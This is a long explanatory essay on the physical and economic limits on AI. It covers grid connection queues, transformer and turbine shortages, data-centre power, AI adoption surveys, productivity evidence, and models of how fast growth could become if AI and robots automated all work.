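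Britain's experience suggests that clearing a grid connection queue does not by itself bring connections forward, because the substations still have to be built. Its system operator reported that the queue had fallen from more than 700 GW to 283 GW in about a year. Most of the capacity that lost a fixed connection date belonged to developers who had opted out of a firm offer. Yet 210 of the 340 projects promised protection were still due to have their connection date or location changed, according to GridteamAI's *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (2026).

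### Lines, transformers and turbines

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that new grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, compared with 1 to 5 years for a wind or solar project. SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, is an extreme case. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and began building it in 2023, after years of environmental reviews and route changes. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026) reported that the 3,650-megawatt wind farm the line serves was due to start operating in 2026.

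Government policy can also make new lines less likely. In August 2026, the US Energy Department cancelled three national transmission corridors it had proposed, where lines could have received federal loans and help with permits (DiGangi, 2026, *DOE cancels 3 national transmission corridors, citing ‘Green New Scam’*).

Waiting for equipment has become another cause of delay. Large transformers change the voltage of electricity as it moves between power plants, long-distance lines and users. Before the pandemic, buyers waited about a year for one. By mid-2025 the average wait in the United States was 128 weeks, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Manufacturers build many of them to order, partly by hand, and need specialised steel and workers experienced in winding the coils.

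Gas turbines are scarcer still. Three companies make most of the large ones. GE Vernova, the biggest, had orders and reservations for about 80 GW at the end of 2025 and planned to make 20 GW a year, so a new customer faced a wait of about four years. Interconnection.fyi counted 305 GW of gas projects in American queues in June 2026, up 66% in eighteen months. Even if a third of that capacity comes from steam turbines, which run on the gas turbines' waste heat, GE Vernova would need ten years to make the rest. Developers will drop many of these projects, as they have in the past.

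The turbine makers have been slow to expand because they remember the last boom. They added capacity around 2000, American orders collapsed within a few years, and the industry had too many factories for most of the next two decades.

### How long do AI data centres wait?

Developers can build a large data centre in one to two years, and occasionally much faster, but getting power often takes longer. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, warned that new sites above 100 MW might wait up to seven years. In 2026 a site that needs a new power plant on the grid could expect to wait about five years, if the plant takes as long as recent ones. A site near an existing plant or substation with spare capacity may wait much less. Berkeley Lab's survey covers only generators, and information on waits for large electricity users is patchy.

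Requests to connect to the grid are a poor guide to demand. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had requests for 293 GW of data centres in September 2026, almost nine times its record peak demand, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Developers often apply in several places for one project, or in the hope of selling their place in the queue. Howland's *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (2026) reports that the head of the power company Vistra blamed such speculation for overstated queues, especially in Texas. Oncor put forward only 45 GW under a new Texas process that sorts large users before studying them. An audit in December was due to check whether developers had been truthful about those 45 GW.

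Companies that don't want to wait can generate their own power. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened a data centre in Memphis 122 days after work began. It used trailer-mounted gas turbines because the local grid could at first supply only a small part of the power it needed. Residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution, and the company ran turbines for about a year before it got a permit for them. On-site plants are usually less efficient than large power stations, and they need spare units in case one fails.

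The extra cost is small compared with the value of an earlier start. Suppose on-site power costs $50 per megawatt-hour more than grid power. For a 1 GW data centre running all year, the difference is

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $50 ≈ $440 million

If the chips in that data centre cost $30 billion and last five years, they lose about $6 billion of value a year. A company would try not to buy them before it had power, so $6 billion is not the true cost of waiting. But if the company expects to earn back the price of the chips, starting a year earlier is probably worth far more than $440 million.

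Another way to connect sooner is to use less power when the grid is under strain. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25% over the year. Each cut would last about two hours on average, short enough for batteries to cover many of them. The estimate ignores limits on transmission lines, so the amount that could connect is lower. Google agreed in 2025 to reduce its AI computing at busy times for two American utilities, which suggests that at least some of this work can wait.

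Firms can also move to regions with more spare power. This works better for training AI models, which can happen almost anywhere, than for services that need to be near their users. The benefit also tends to be temporary, because the queue for grid connections grows wherever developers go.

### New rules for large users

American rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid are changing quickly. In December 2025 FERC, the federal energy regulator, told the grid operator PJM to write clear rules for data centres built next to power plants. In June 2026 it approved a scheme in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, that connects large users faster if they accept power interruptions. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026) describes both.

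On 18 June FERC gave all six regional grid operators under its authority 60 days to defend or change their rules for large users. It asked them to consider faster studies, services for flexible users and ways to stop data centres from passing their costs to other customers. The orders don't change any rules by themselves, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

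PJM wanted to be able to cut off large users that had not arranged matching new power plants. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, partly because it intruded on the powers of the states (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A data centre and the plant meant to supply it would then no longer wait in separate queues, which would deal with one form of the circular problem.

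Texas, whose main grid is outside most of FERC's authority, is considering making large users pay their own connection costs instead of spreading them over everyone's bills, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. This should discourage speculative requests, but it could also bring back the wind-farm problem if the first user in an area has to pay for a line that later users will share.

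### China

China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, roughly ten times as much as the United States added and equal to about 40% of total American capacity. More than 430 GW of it was wind and solar, which produce well below their full capacity most of the time, so the gain in output was smaller than the capacity figure suggests. Electricity use, a better measure, grew by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, enough to run 57 data centres of 1 GW each around the clock.

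China can build this quickly partly because state-owned grid companies plan lines well before customers need them and can count on political support when they need land. One of them built a 3,300-kilometre line from Xinjiang to Anhui in about three years. China also makes most of its own transformers, and demand has grown fast for decades, so its factories and construction crews have had steady work.

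But Chinese planners have also got the order of construction wrong. Developers in the north-western province of Gansu built wind farms much faster than the grid company built lines to carry their power away. In 2016 the province wasted 43% of the wind power it could have produced, even though on paper those wind farms had been quick to connect.

### Physical work, procedure and price

Most of the delay in building a long power line in the United States is procedural. The SunZia line spent 17 years in planning and approval and about three in construction, while China built a line almost four times as long in about three years. Some of SunZia's reviews presumably improved the route, so not all of the 17 years were wasted.

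The delay for an ordinary power plant has a more even mix of causes. If the wait for an agreement is a little over three years and the studies take 15 months, as at PJM, the project mostly waits its turn for the other two years or so. Removing that wait would cut a five-year total to three. This estimate is optimistic because it combines one region's study times with a national median, and because some plants would then have to wait for transformers instead. In practice, Texas saves about one year.

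The remaining years of delay have largely physical causes, but price affects them too. Turbine manufacturers could expand their factories if customers committed to buying for ten or fifteen years, but few will. Until the factories expand, higher bids mostly change who gets the turbines, because a data centre owner who pays extra for an earlier delivery slot moves another buyer back.

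## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

People have taken up generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, much faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more than half of American adults were using generative AI. People could try a chatbot without waiting for a new network because they already had phones, computers and internet connections. But firms have adopted AI at a fairly ordinary pace, and more than half of the workers who use it save two hours a week or less.

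### People and firms

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. Their paper *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) compares the use of three technologies three years after each reached the mass market. About 55% of adults used generative AI by then, compared with 20% who used personal computers in 1984 and 30% who used the internet in 1998.

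AI's lead is smaller at work. The share of employed people who say they use generative AI for their job rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. About 25% of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and the share did not reach 47% until 1993.

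If everyone eventually uses generative AI at work, a logistic curve through the 2024 and 2026 figures gives a takeover time of about 15 years. The same calculation for computers between 1984 and 1993 gives about 41 years. But a single logistic curve does not fit AI's whole history, because use at work rose from almost nothing to 33% in the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, then by only 12 percentage points in the next 21 months.

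The comparison also favors AI, because an office in 1981 had to pay at least $1,565 for an IBM PC, more than $5,000 in today's money, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. Some AI users have therefore made much less of a commitment than the first PC users did.

AI adoption by firms looks less unusual. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI in the six months to May 2026. The rate was around 9% in mid-2025, but much of the increase probably came from a change in the survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions" instead of only in "producing goods or services".

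TechInformed reports that just over 21% of American firms used AI by the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier. The share was 18% at the turn of the year. If it keeps growing at that pace along a logistic curve towards 100%, half of American firms will use AI around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. The industrial innovations Mansfield studied took five to ten years to reach half the firms in an industry. Two survey results a few months apart are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show no sign that AI is spreading unusually fast.

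Other surveys of firms give much higher adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's rate of 18% for late 2025 with 78% from a survey of senior business leaders. One difference is that the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, whereas the 78% figure is weighted by number of employees. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, which TechInformed suggests helps to reconcile the two figures.

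*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, weighted the bureau's results by employment, but this raised the rate of AI use only to 32%. The remaining 46-point gap between the surveys must come from differences in their samples and questions. Some workers also use AI at firms that report no use. In the same period, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, more than the share who worked at firms that reported using any AI. Government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out, may account for part of the difference.

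### How much do people use it?

Most of these surveys count someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who works with AI all day. Gallup asks American workers how often they use AI, and The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports the results. The table combines these results with two measures from Bick and colleagues' survey, including the time savings in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

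| Measure | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Early 2026 | 50% | The Common Sense |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Spring 2026 | 45% | FRED |
| Workers who use AI at work at least a few times a week | Early 2026 | 28% | The Common Sense |
| Workers who use AI at work daily | Early 2026 | 13% | The Common Sense |
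| Work hours that generative AI saves | Early 2026 | 2.2% | FRED |

The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar results from a survey of workers. Among people who used AI at work, 24% had used it every day in the previous week and 30% had not used it at all. Of those who had used it that week, a quarter thought it saved them less than an hour and another 31% thought it saved one to two hours.

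A saving of 2.2% is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, or about two hours for each worker who uses AI. A year earlier the saving was 1.6%. If employers had turned all the additional time saved into output, productivity growth over the year would have been about half a percentage point higher. The true effect could be smaller, because people may overestimate the time they save or spend it on something else. It could also be larger, because the measure excludes improvements in the quality of work and anything that AI does without a person.

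For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the main tasks in their occupation they used AI for. The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one out of six. No task has a usage rate above 70%. The St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), adds that fewer than 3% of tasks have a usage rate of 50% or more.

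People who do nearly the same work therefore differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. Bick and colleagues think this may be because AI takes some effort to learn, after which people find more uses for it. Experienced users do apply it to more of their tasks, though enthusiasts would probably have started earlier and used it more anyway. If the explanation is even partly right, people will use AI for more of their tasks as they gain experience, whether or not the models improve.

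### What holds firms back?

Economists gave similar evidence to Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, at a conference in November 2026. They described AI use as "wide but shallow" and said that firms, more than the technology, set the pace of adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists Nicholas Bloom of Stanford and Cecilia Rouse, head of the Brookings Institution, among the speakers.

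The executives interviewed for *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) mostly described trouble with reorganising. Employees say AI makes them more productive, but their companies see little result. One manager had inherited a $10 million AI bill and could not find out what the company had got for it. Some banks have stopped projects because they fear hackers or having to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want. Anthropic, which sells AI models, told investors that organisations' "natural resistance to change" limits its growth.

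Faster tasks do not necessarily make a company faster. In software development, for example, AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to build. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a new feature, doing it five times faster speeds up the whole job only about 1.5 times. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas gives the same reason for why gains on single tasks are hard to find in national data.

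Good management seems to help firms adopt AI. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, scored British firms on their management in 2020, using 23 questions on topics such as targets and promotion, and then checked which used AI in 2023. Each extra 0.1 on the 0-to-1 management scale went with a 2.5 to 2.8 percentage point higher chance of using AI, after allowing for size, industry and other differences. This link was stronger for AI than for cloud computing, robots or specialised software.

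AI cannot have caused the better scores, because the researchers measured management three years earlier. But well-managed firms may also have had better data or more skilled staff. The survey is also from an early stage, when only 8.6% of the firms used AI and 9.2% had tested it without putting it to use. A later official survey found that by 2025, 24% of British firms with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 44% of those with 250 or more.

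Large firms can spread the cost of reorganising over more staff and are more likely to have the other systems that AI needs. According to the World Bank's *Making AI work*, most multinationals introduce AI only in subsidiaries that already use cloud computing and software for managing the whole business.

### What shows up in output?

The clearest economic effect so far comes from building data centres. American spending on them and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what this has added to GDP. By the third quarter of 2026 the spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that three-quarters of the extra went on imports, which add nothing to American output. That leaves

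1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

and the full model also gives 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to 0.6%.

These gains come from spending on AI rather than using it, so building the data centres would have raised GDP just as much if they had then stood idle. Furman thinks higher productivity is also beginning to add something, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

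Productivity growth picked up before most companies had adopted AI. Output per hour grew by about 2.4% a year over three years, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the pickup mainly to earlier causes, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for changes in hours or in how intensively firms use their existing capacity.

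Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, find that total factor productivity has grown at close to its historical average during the investment boom. They think this fits the start of a J-curve, and it does, but productivity growth would look much the same at this stage if the technology were never going to raise it.

The more optimistic evidence comes from firms. TechInformed describes a March 2026 Atlanta Fed paper that found gains in labour productivity that varied by industry and predicted that they would grow during the year, most in finance and highly skilled services. At the November conference, the head of the lending company Affirm said that AI had made its engineers five times as productive (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). The payments company Stripe said that twice as many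 new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year before. As in manufacturing, large gains may appear first at young firms.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagrees. He told clients that AI had brought no financial payoff outside the technology industry, citing flat profit margins and revenue per worker at other large companies. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if competing firms all cut their costs and then their prices, customers benefit and margins need not change. The Atlanta Fed's finding is probably right for some industries, but the gains are still too small to identify in the national figures.

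### Where software's advantage ends

Most people could start using generative AI without buying anything or waiting for an installer, and could give it instructions in ordinary language. People in most countries could also use ChatGPT almost from its launch, whereas the internet took six years on average to arrive in a country.

AI use is still very uneven across countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Comin and Mestieri found that other recent technologies also arrived quickly but were used unevenly.

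AI still needs physical equipment, but suppliers, rather than users, have to provide it and find the chips and electricity. Answering an occasional chatbot question takes little computing, but running an agent all day takes far more, so heavier use depends on how fast companies can build data centres.

AI also spreads more slowly where the work is physical. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that, across the United States, AI use is much higher in information, professional services, education and finance than in agriculture, transport and construction. A firm that wants AI to move goods or build houses has to wait for robots or self-driving vehicles, and AI-designed drugs still have to go through trials. There is little sign so far that firms are building new plants to use AI. Furman's figures show that spending on factory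 construction fell by 22% in a year, though interest rates and other causes may explain the fall.

Regulation is the other limit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who is helping to lead the Federal Reserve's study of AI and jobs, told the November conference that health care, education and housing are "not legally allowed to have rapid change". He expects this to limit job losses and growth. But the head of Providence, a large hospital group, said at the same event that software for writing up appointments saves some of the group's doctors two to four hours a day. The doctors still make the diagnoses, so Providence did not need approval to use an AI as a doctor. Even in heavily regulated industries, a good deal of the work is paperwork that AI can take over without a change in the law.

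### Would more capable AI spread in the same way?

A much better model could reach its first users even faster than ChatGPT did, because existing customers can often use a new version of a chatbot the day it is released. The owner of a steam-powered factory could not upgrade that quickly, and this difference would remain however capable the models became.

Current surveys are a much poorer guide to how intensively firms would use such a model. In early 2026, workers mostly used AI to help with tasks, and someone had to decide what to give it and check the result. An AI that could do a whole job might require less reorganisation, just as a firm can hire an experienced accountant without redesigning its accounts department. But the banks could worry more about liability, because a more independent agent can do more damage before anyone notices.

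Software engineering may offer the closest preview of how AI could change other work. Executives disagree about the value of AI in most departments, but there is little doubt that it has changed how engineers work. Software is unusually well suited to AI, however, because engineers can test code within minutes and undo most mistakes, and they rarely need a permit. A hospital that gave AI the same freedom in treating patients could not undo the AI's mistakes as easily.

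Slow growth in use so far does not rule out a sudden jump, as the threshold model of the reaper shows. If many firms are waiting for AI that can work for a day without supervision, or that costs less than an employee, the share of firms using AI could stay near 20% for years and then rise quickly. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI would give little warning.

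## How fast could output grow if AI and robots could do all human work?

Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, could also control machines, so in time it might do physical work as well. Estimates of the effect on growth differ widely. In one simulation in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

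Much of the gap between economists and AI optimists comes from their different assumptions about the work that machines can't yet do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks in production.

### Weak links

When every task in production has to go well, the worst-performed task, or weak link, limits the result. Economists illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although nearly everything else on board worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the people who work at these desks are not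 100 million times more productive.

A model with two tasks, which works much like Amdahl's law, shows why. Let A and B be the amounts of each task that get done, and let output be

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B are both 1, output is 1. If machines raise A tenfold and B stays at 1, output rises only to 2/(0.1 + 1) = 1.82. Even unlimited A would raise output only to 2.

That limit holds only if B stays constant. Suppose each task starts with one worker. Once machines do all of A, A's worker can help with B, which doubles B and raises the limit from 2 to 4.

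Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of the paper, bottlenecks can limit how much automation raises growth, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The two-task formula has a σ of 0.5. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and the amount of every other task stays the same, output is multiplied by

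(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating half of everything that workers are paid to do, which is about a third of GDP. Output then rises by 18% with σ at 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50% with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, it more than triples. The result is therefore very sensitive to σ, which economists can only estimate roughly. These calculations also leave out workers moving to the remaining tasks, which the full model allows.

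### Why the gains come late

Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and machines take over 1% of them each year. Machines do their tasks in any quantity, and people share out whatever is left. Output is then limited by the number of people available for each remaining task, so it is proportional to

1 / (share of tasks that people still do)

Output takes 50 years to double and another 25 to double again. By year 90 it is ten times its starting level, and by year 99 it is a hundred times that level. The yearly growth rate averages 1.4% in the first 50 years and about 50% between years 95 and 99, although machines take over tasks at a constant pace.

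*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds the same pattern in a more general model. The harder it is to substitute one task for another, the more of the growth comes when machines take over the last few tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise argues that growth will not speed up much until machines have replaced the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On any given task, machines improved by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even if existing machines had improved just as much.

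They then simulated the future with a model in which automation helps people produce new ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at their historical pace. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

| | Historical pace | Computer industry's pace |
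|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite just before 2060, unless people always have to do some tasks |

Infinite income is a mathematical result, and in practice something the model leaves out would stop it. The dates in the right-hand column also need care, because the simulation starts in 2020 and actual growth since then has been nowhere near 4.2% to 6%. The interval is more useful than the dates. In the model, growth approaches 10% about twenty years after machines everywhere begin to improve as computers have.

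The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. But at the historical pace the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from decades of slow growth which path the economy was on.

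These simulations are less reliable than their precise numbers make them seem. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The forecasts have also changed between drafts. In an earlier draft, output was 4% above trend by 2040. In a more recent one, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

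### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, instead assumes that AI and robots can already do all the work needed in industry, and asks how fast an industrial economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers.

Today a country that doubled its number of factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. This is one reason why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove that limit, and they might be cheap. If a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour, around the clock, it pays for itself in

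30,000 / (30 × 24) ≈ 42 days

The speed of growth then depends on how quickly factories, mines and power plants can produce more of themselves. Suppose a group of factories worth $100 million makes goods worth $130 million a year. They use $65 million of materials and energy and spend $5 million replacing worn-out machines. If the other $60 million goes into new factories, the group grows by 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months.

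Real industries depend on one another, so Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and other official data show how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. For every product, the calculation requires that

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

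John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth rate at which all these equations can hold at once. Growing at that rate requires a particular mix of industries, in which construction and machinery have a far larger share than they do today.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical series, adds the complications one at a time. Each row in this table of doubling times includes the complications from the rows above it.

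| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment takes 1 month and buildings 6 months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume a large part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The headline doubling time of one year requires the economy to reinvest all its output. If it reinvests half, output doubles every 20 months, ignoring construction delays. With those delays included, reinvesting everything gives a doubling time well under two years.

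Binder's tables suggest that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would slow growth considerably, though he says it would make little difference. If plants run as they do now, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is still far faster than any large economy has ever grown, so his main conclusion holds even if robots and computing cost much more than he expects.

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive, so the methods use a lot of machinery to save workers. With cheap robot labour, some older methods that needed more workers and less machinery would make sense again. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to four to eight months without any new technology. This estimate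 is much less certain than the first one, because it extrapolates from firms' responses to small wage changes to a world where labour costs almost nothing.

### What a construction delay does to growth

How much a building delay slows this kind of growth depends on how productive the capital is. Suppose capital produces a fraction k of its own value in new capital each year, and each new unit takes D years to start working. The capital that starts work today is what the economy made D years ago, when it was smaller:

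yearly increase in capital now = k × capital D years ago

If capital grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gD) at that time. Growth therefore has to satisfy

g × e^(gD) = k

With k at 0.7 and no delay, g is 0.7 and capital doubles in about one year. With a one-year delay, g × e^g = 0.7, so g is about 0.45 and doubling takes about 1.55 years. The table gives doubling times for other delays and for capital that is twice as productive.

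| Delay | k = 0.7 | k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 3.1 | 2.3 |

If construction took no time, making capital twice as productive would halve the time output takes to double. With a five-year construction delay, it cuts that time by only about a quarter. Better technology therefore speeds up growth much less once construction takes longer than output takes to double, unless the technology also shortens construction.

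The relevant delay is shorter than the full construction time because builders use materials throughout the project. If spending is spread evenly over a two-year project, the average dollar waits one year. But Binder leaves out the time customers spend waiting for their turn, arguing that the long backlogs for turbines and transformers reflect queues rather than manufacturing time. Leaving out this wait is reasonable for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but less so for the first few years, when everyone would want the same machines and manufacturers would not yet have expanded.

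### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy is badly suited to copying itself. Construction makes up 4.7% of American output but 19.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and machinery would have to rise from 1.1% to 17.1%. Much of the existing capital is houses, shops and offices, which are of little use for making steel.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from one economy to the other. Binder uses electricity and other utilities as a proxy for the whole economy, because every industry needs power and power plants are slow to multiply. If plants run as they do now, utilities double in 4.3 years and reach four times their present size after 6.2 years. If plants run around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years without construction delays. With an average construction delay of half a year and half of output reinvested, the first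 doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

These are the fastest paths for an imaginary planner who knows exactly what every industry will need. Real investors would make mistakes, and some would wait to see whether the boom lasted. Gas turbine makers, for instance, are still cautious because of a boom that ended more than twenty years ago. Binder's estimate of a few years also assumes that AI and robots can already replace every worker, so it excludes the time needed to develop robots that good.

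Correcting some other errors would make the first doubling faster than he estimates. Companies are already building power plants and chip factories for AI, and would probably have built many more by the time full automation was possible. His figure of about 20 million robots after four years is broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's more optimistic estimates of how fast manufacturers could expand.

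### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also expect the number of robots to double about once a year at first, but they give more attention to what comes before and after that stage. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar call the article a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than in their other work.

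Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage will use human workers, because AI will be able to plan and supervise physical work before robots can do it. A worker might wear a camera and an earpiece, and an AI would explain each step. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double as people who lose office jobs move into manual work. Multiplying these three factors gives 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output.

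The threefold gain is probably the weakest of their estimates. It assumes that AI could make the average firm as productive as the best ones, but productivity also depends on things other than management, such as a firm's location and the prices it can charge. Twice as many builders would also need more cranes and cement. The idea itself is more plausible than the number, since AI instructions could help former office workers learn manual jobs faster, which would relieve the labour shortage while robots were still scarce.

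In the second stage, robots staff the factories and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar get their one-year doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturing each year produces goods worth about half its physical capital, after subtracting the cost of materials. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which they shorten because AI could run factories better. Second, they calculate how soon a robot could earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six people on $40,000 a year would take about five months, but building new factories in a hurry would make the doubling time longer. Binder's estimate rests on better data, because the manufacturing figure leaves out mines and power plants, but the two agree fairly well.

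Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience. In the industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs typically halved after production doubled a few times. They therefore expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can reproduce quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. But flies show only that such speeds are physically possible for something with a brain, not how long it would take to design a fly-sized machine that could help build a power station. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* makes the related point that even with a huge number of very capable AI researchers,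 the wait for a futuristic technology would depend on how hard it is to develop.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to begin later and go more slowly than rapid gains in AI itself. Cognitive work is easier to automate because it leaves written records to learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. AI technology also improves faster. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A company can run millions of copies of a good model as soon as it is trained, but it has to build each copy of a good robot.

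AI progress may not speed itself up in this way either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. That figure would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. But the effect has been growing, and they stress that the calculation is rough.

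### Does it matter if people still have to do a few tasks?

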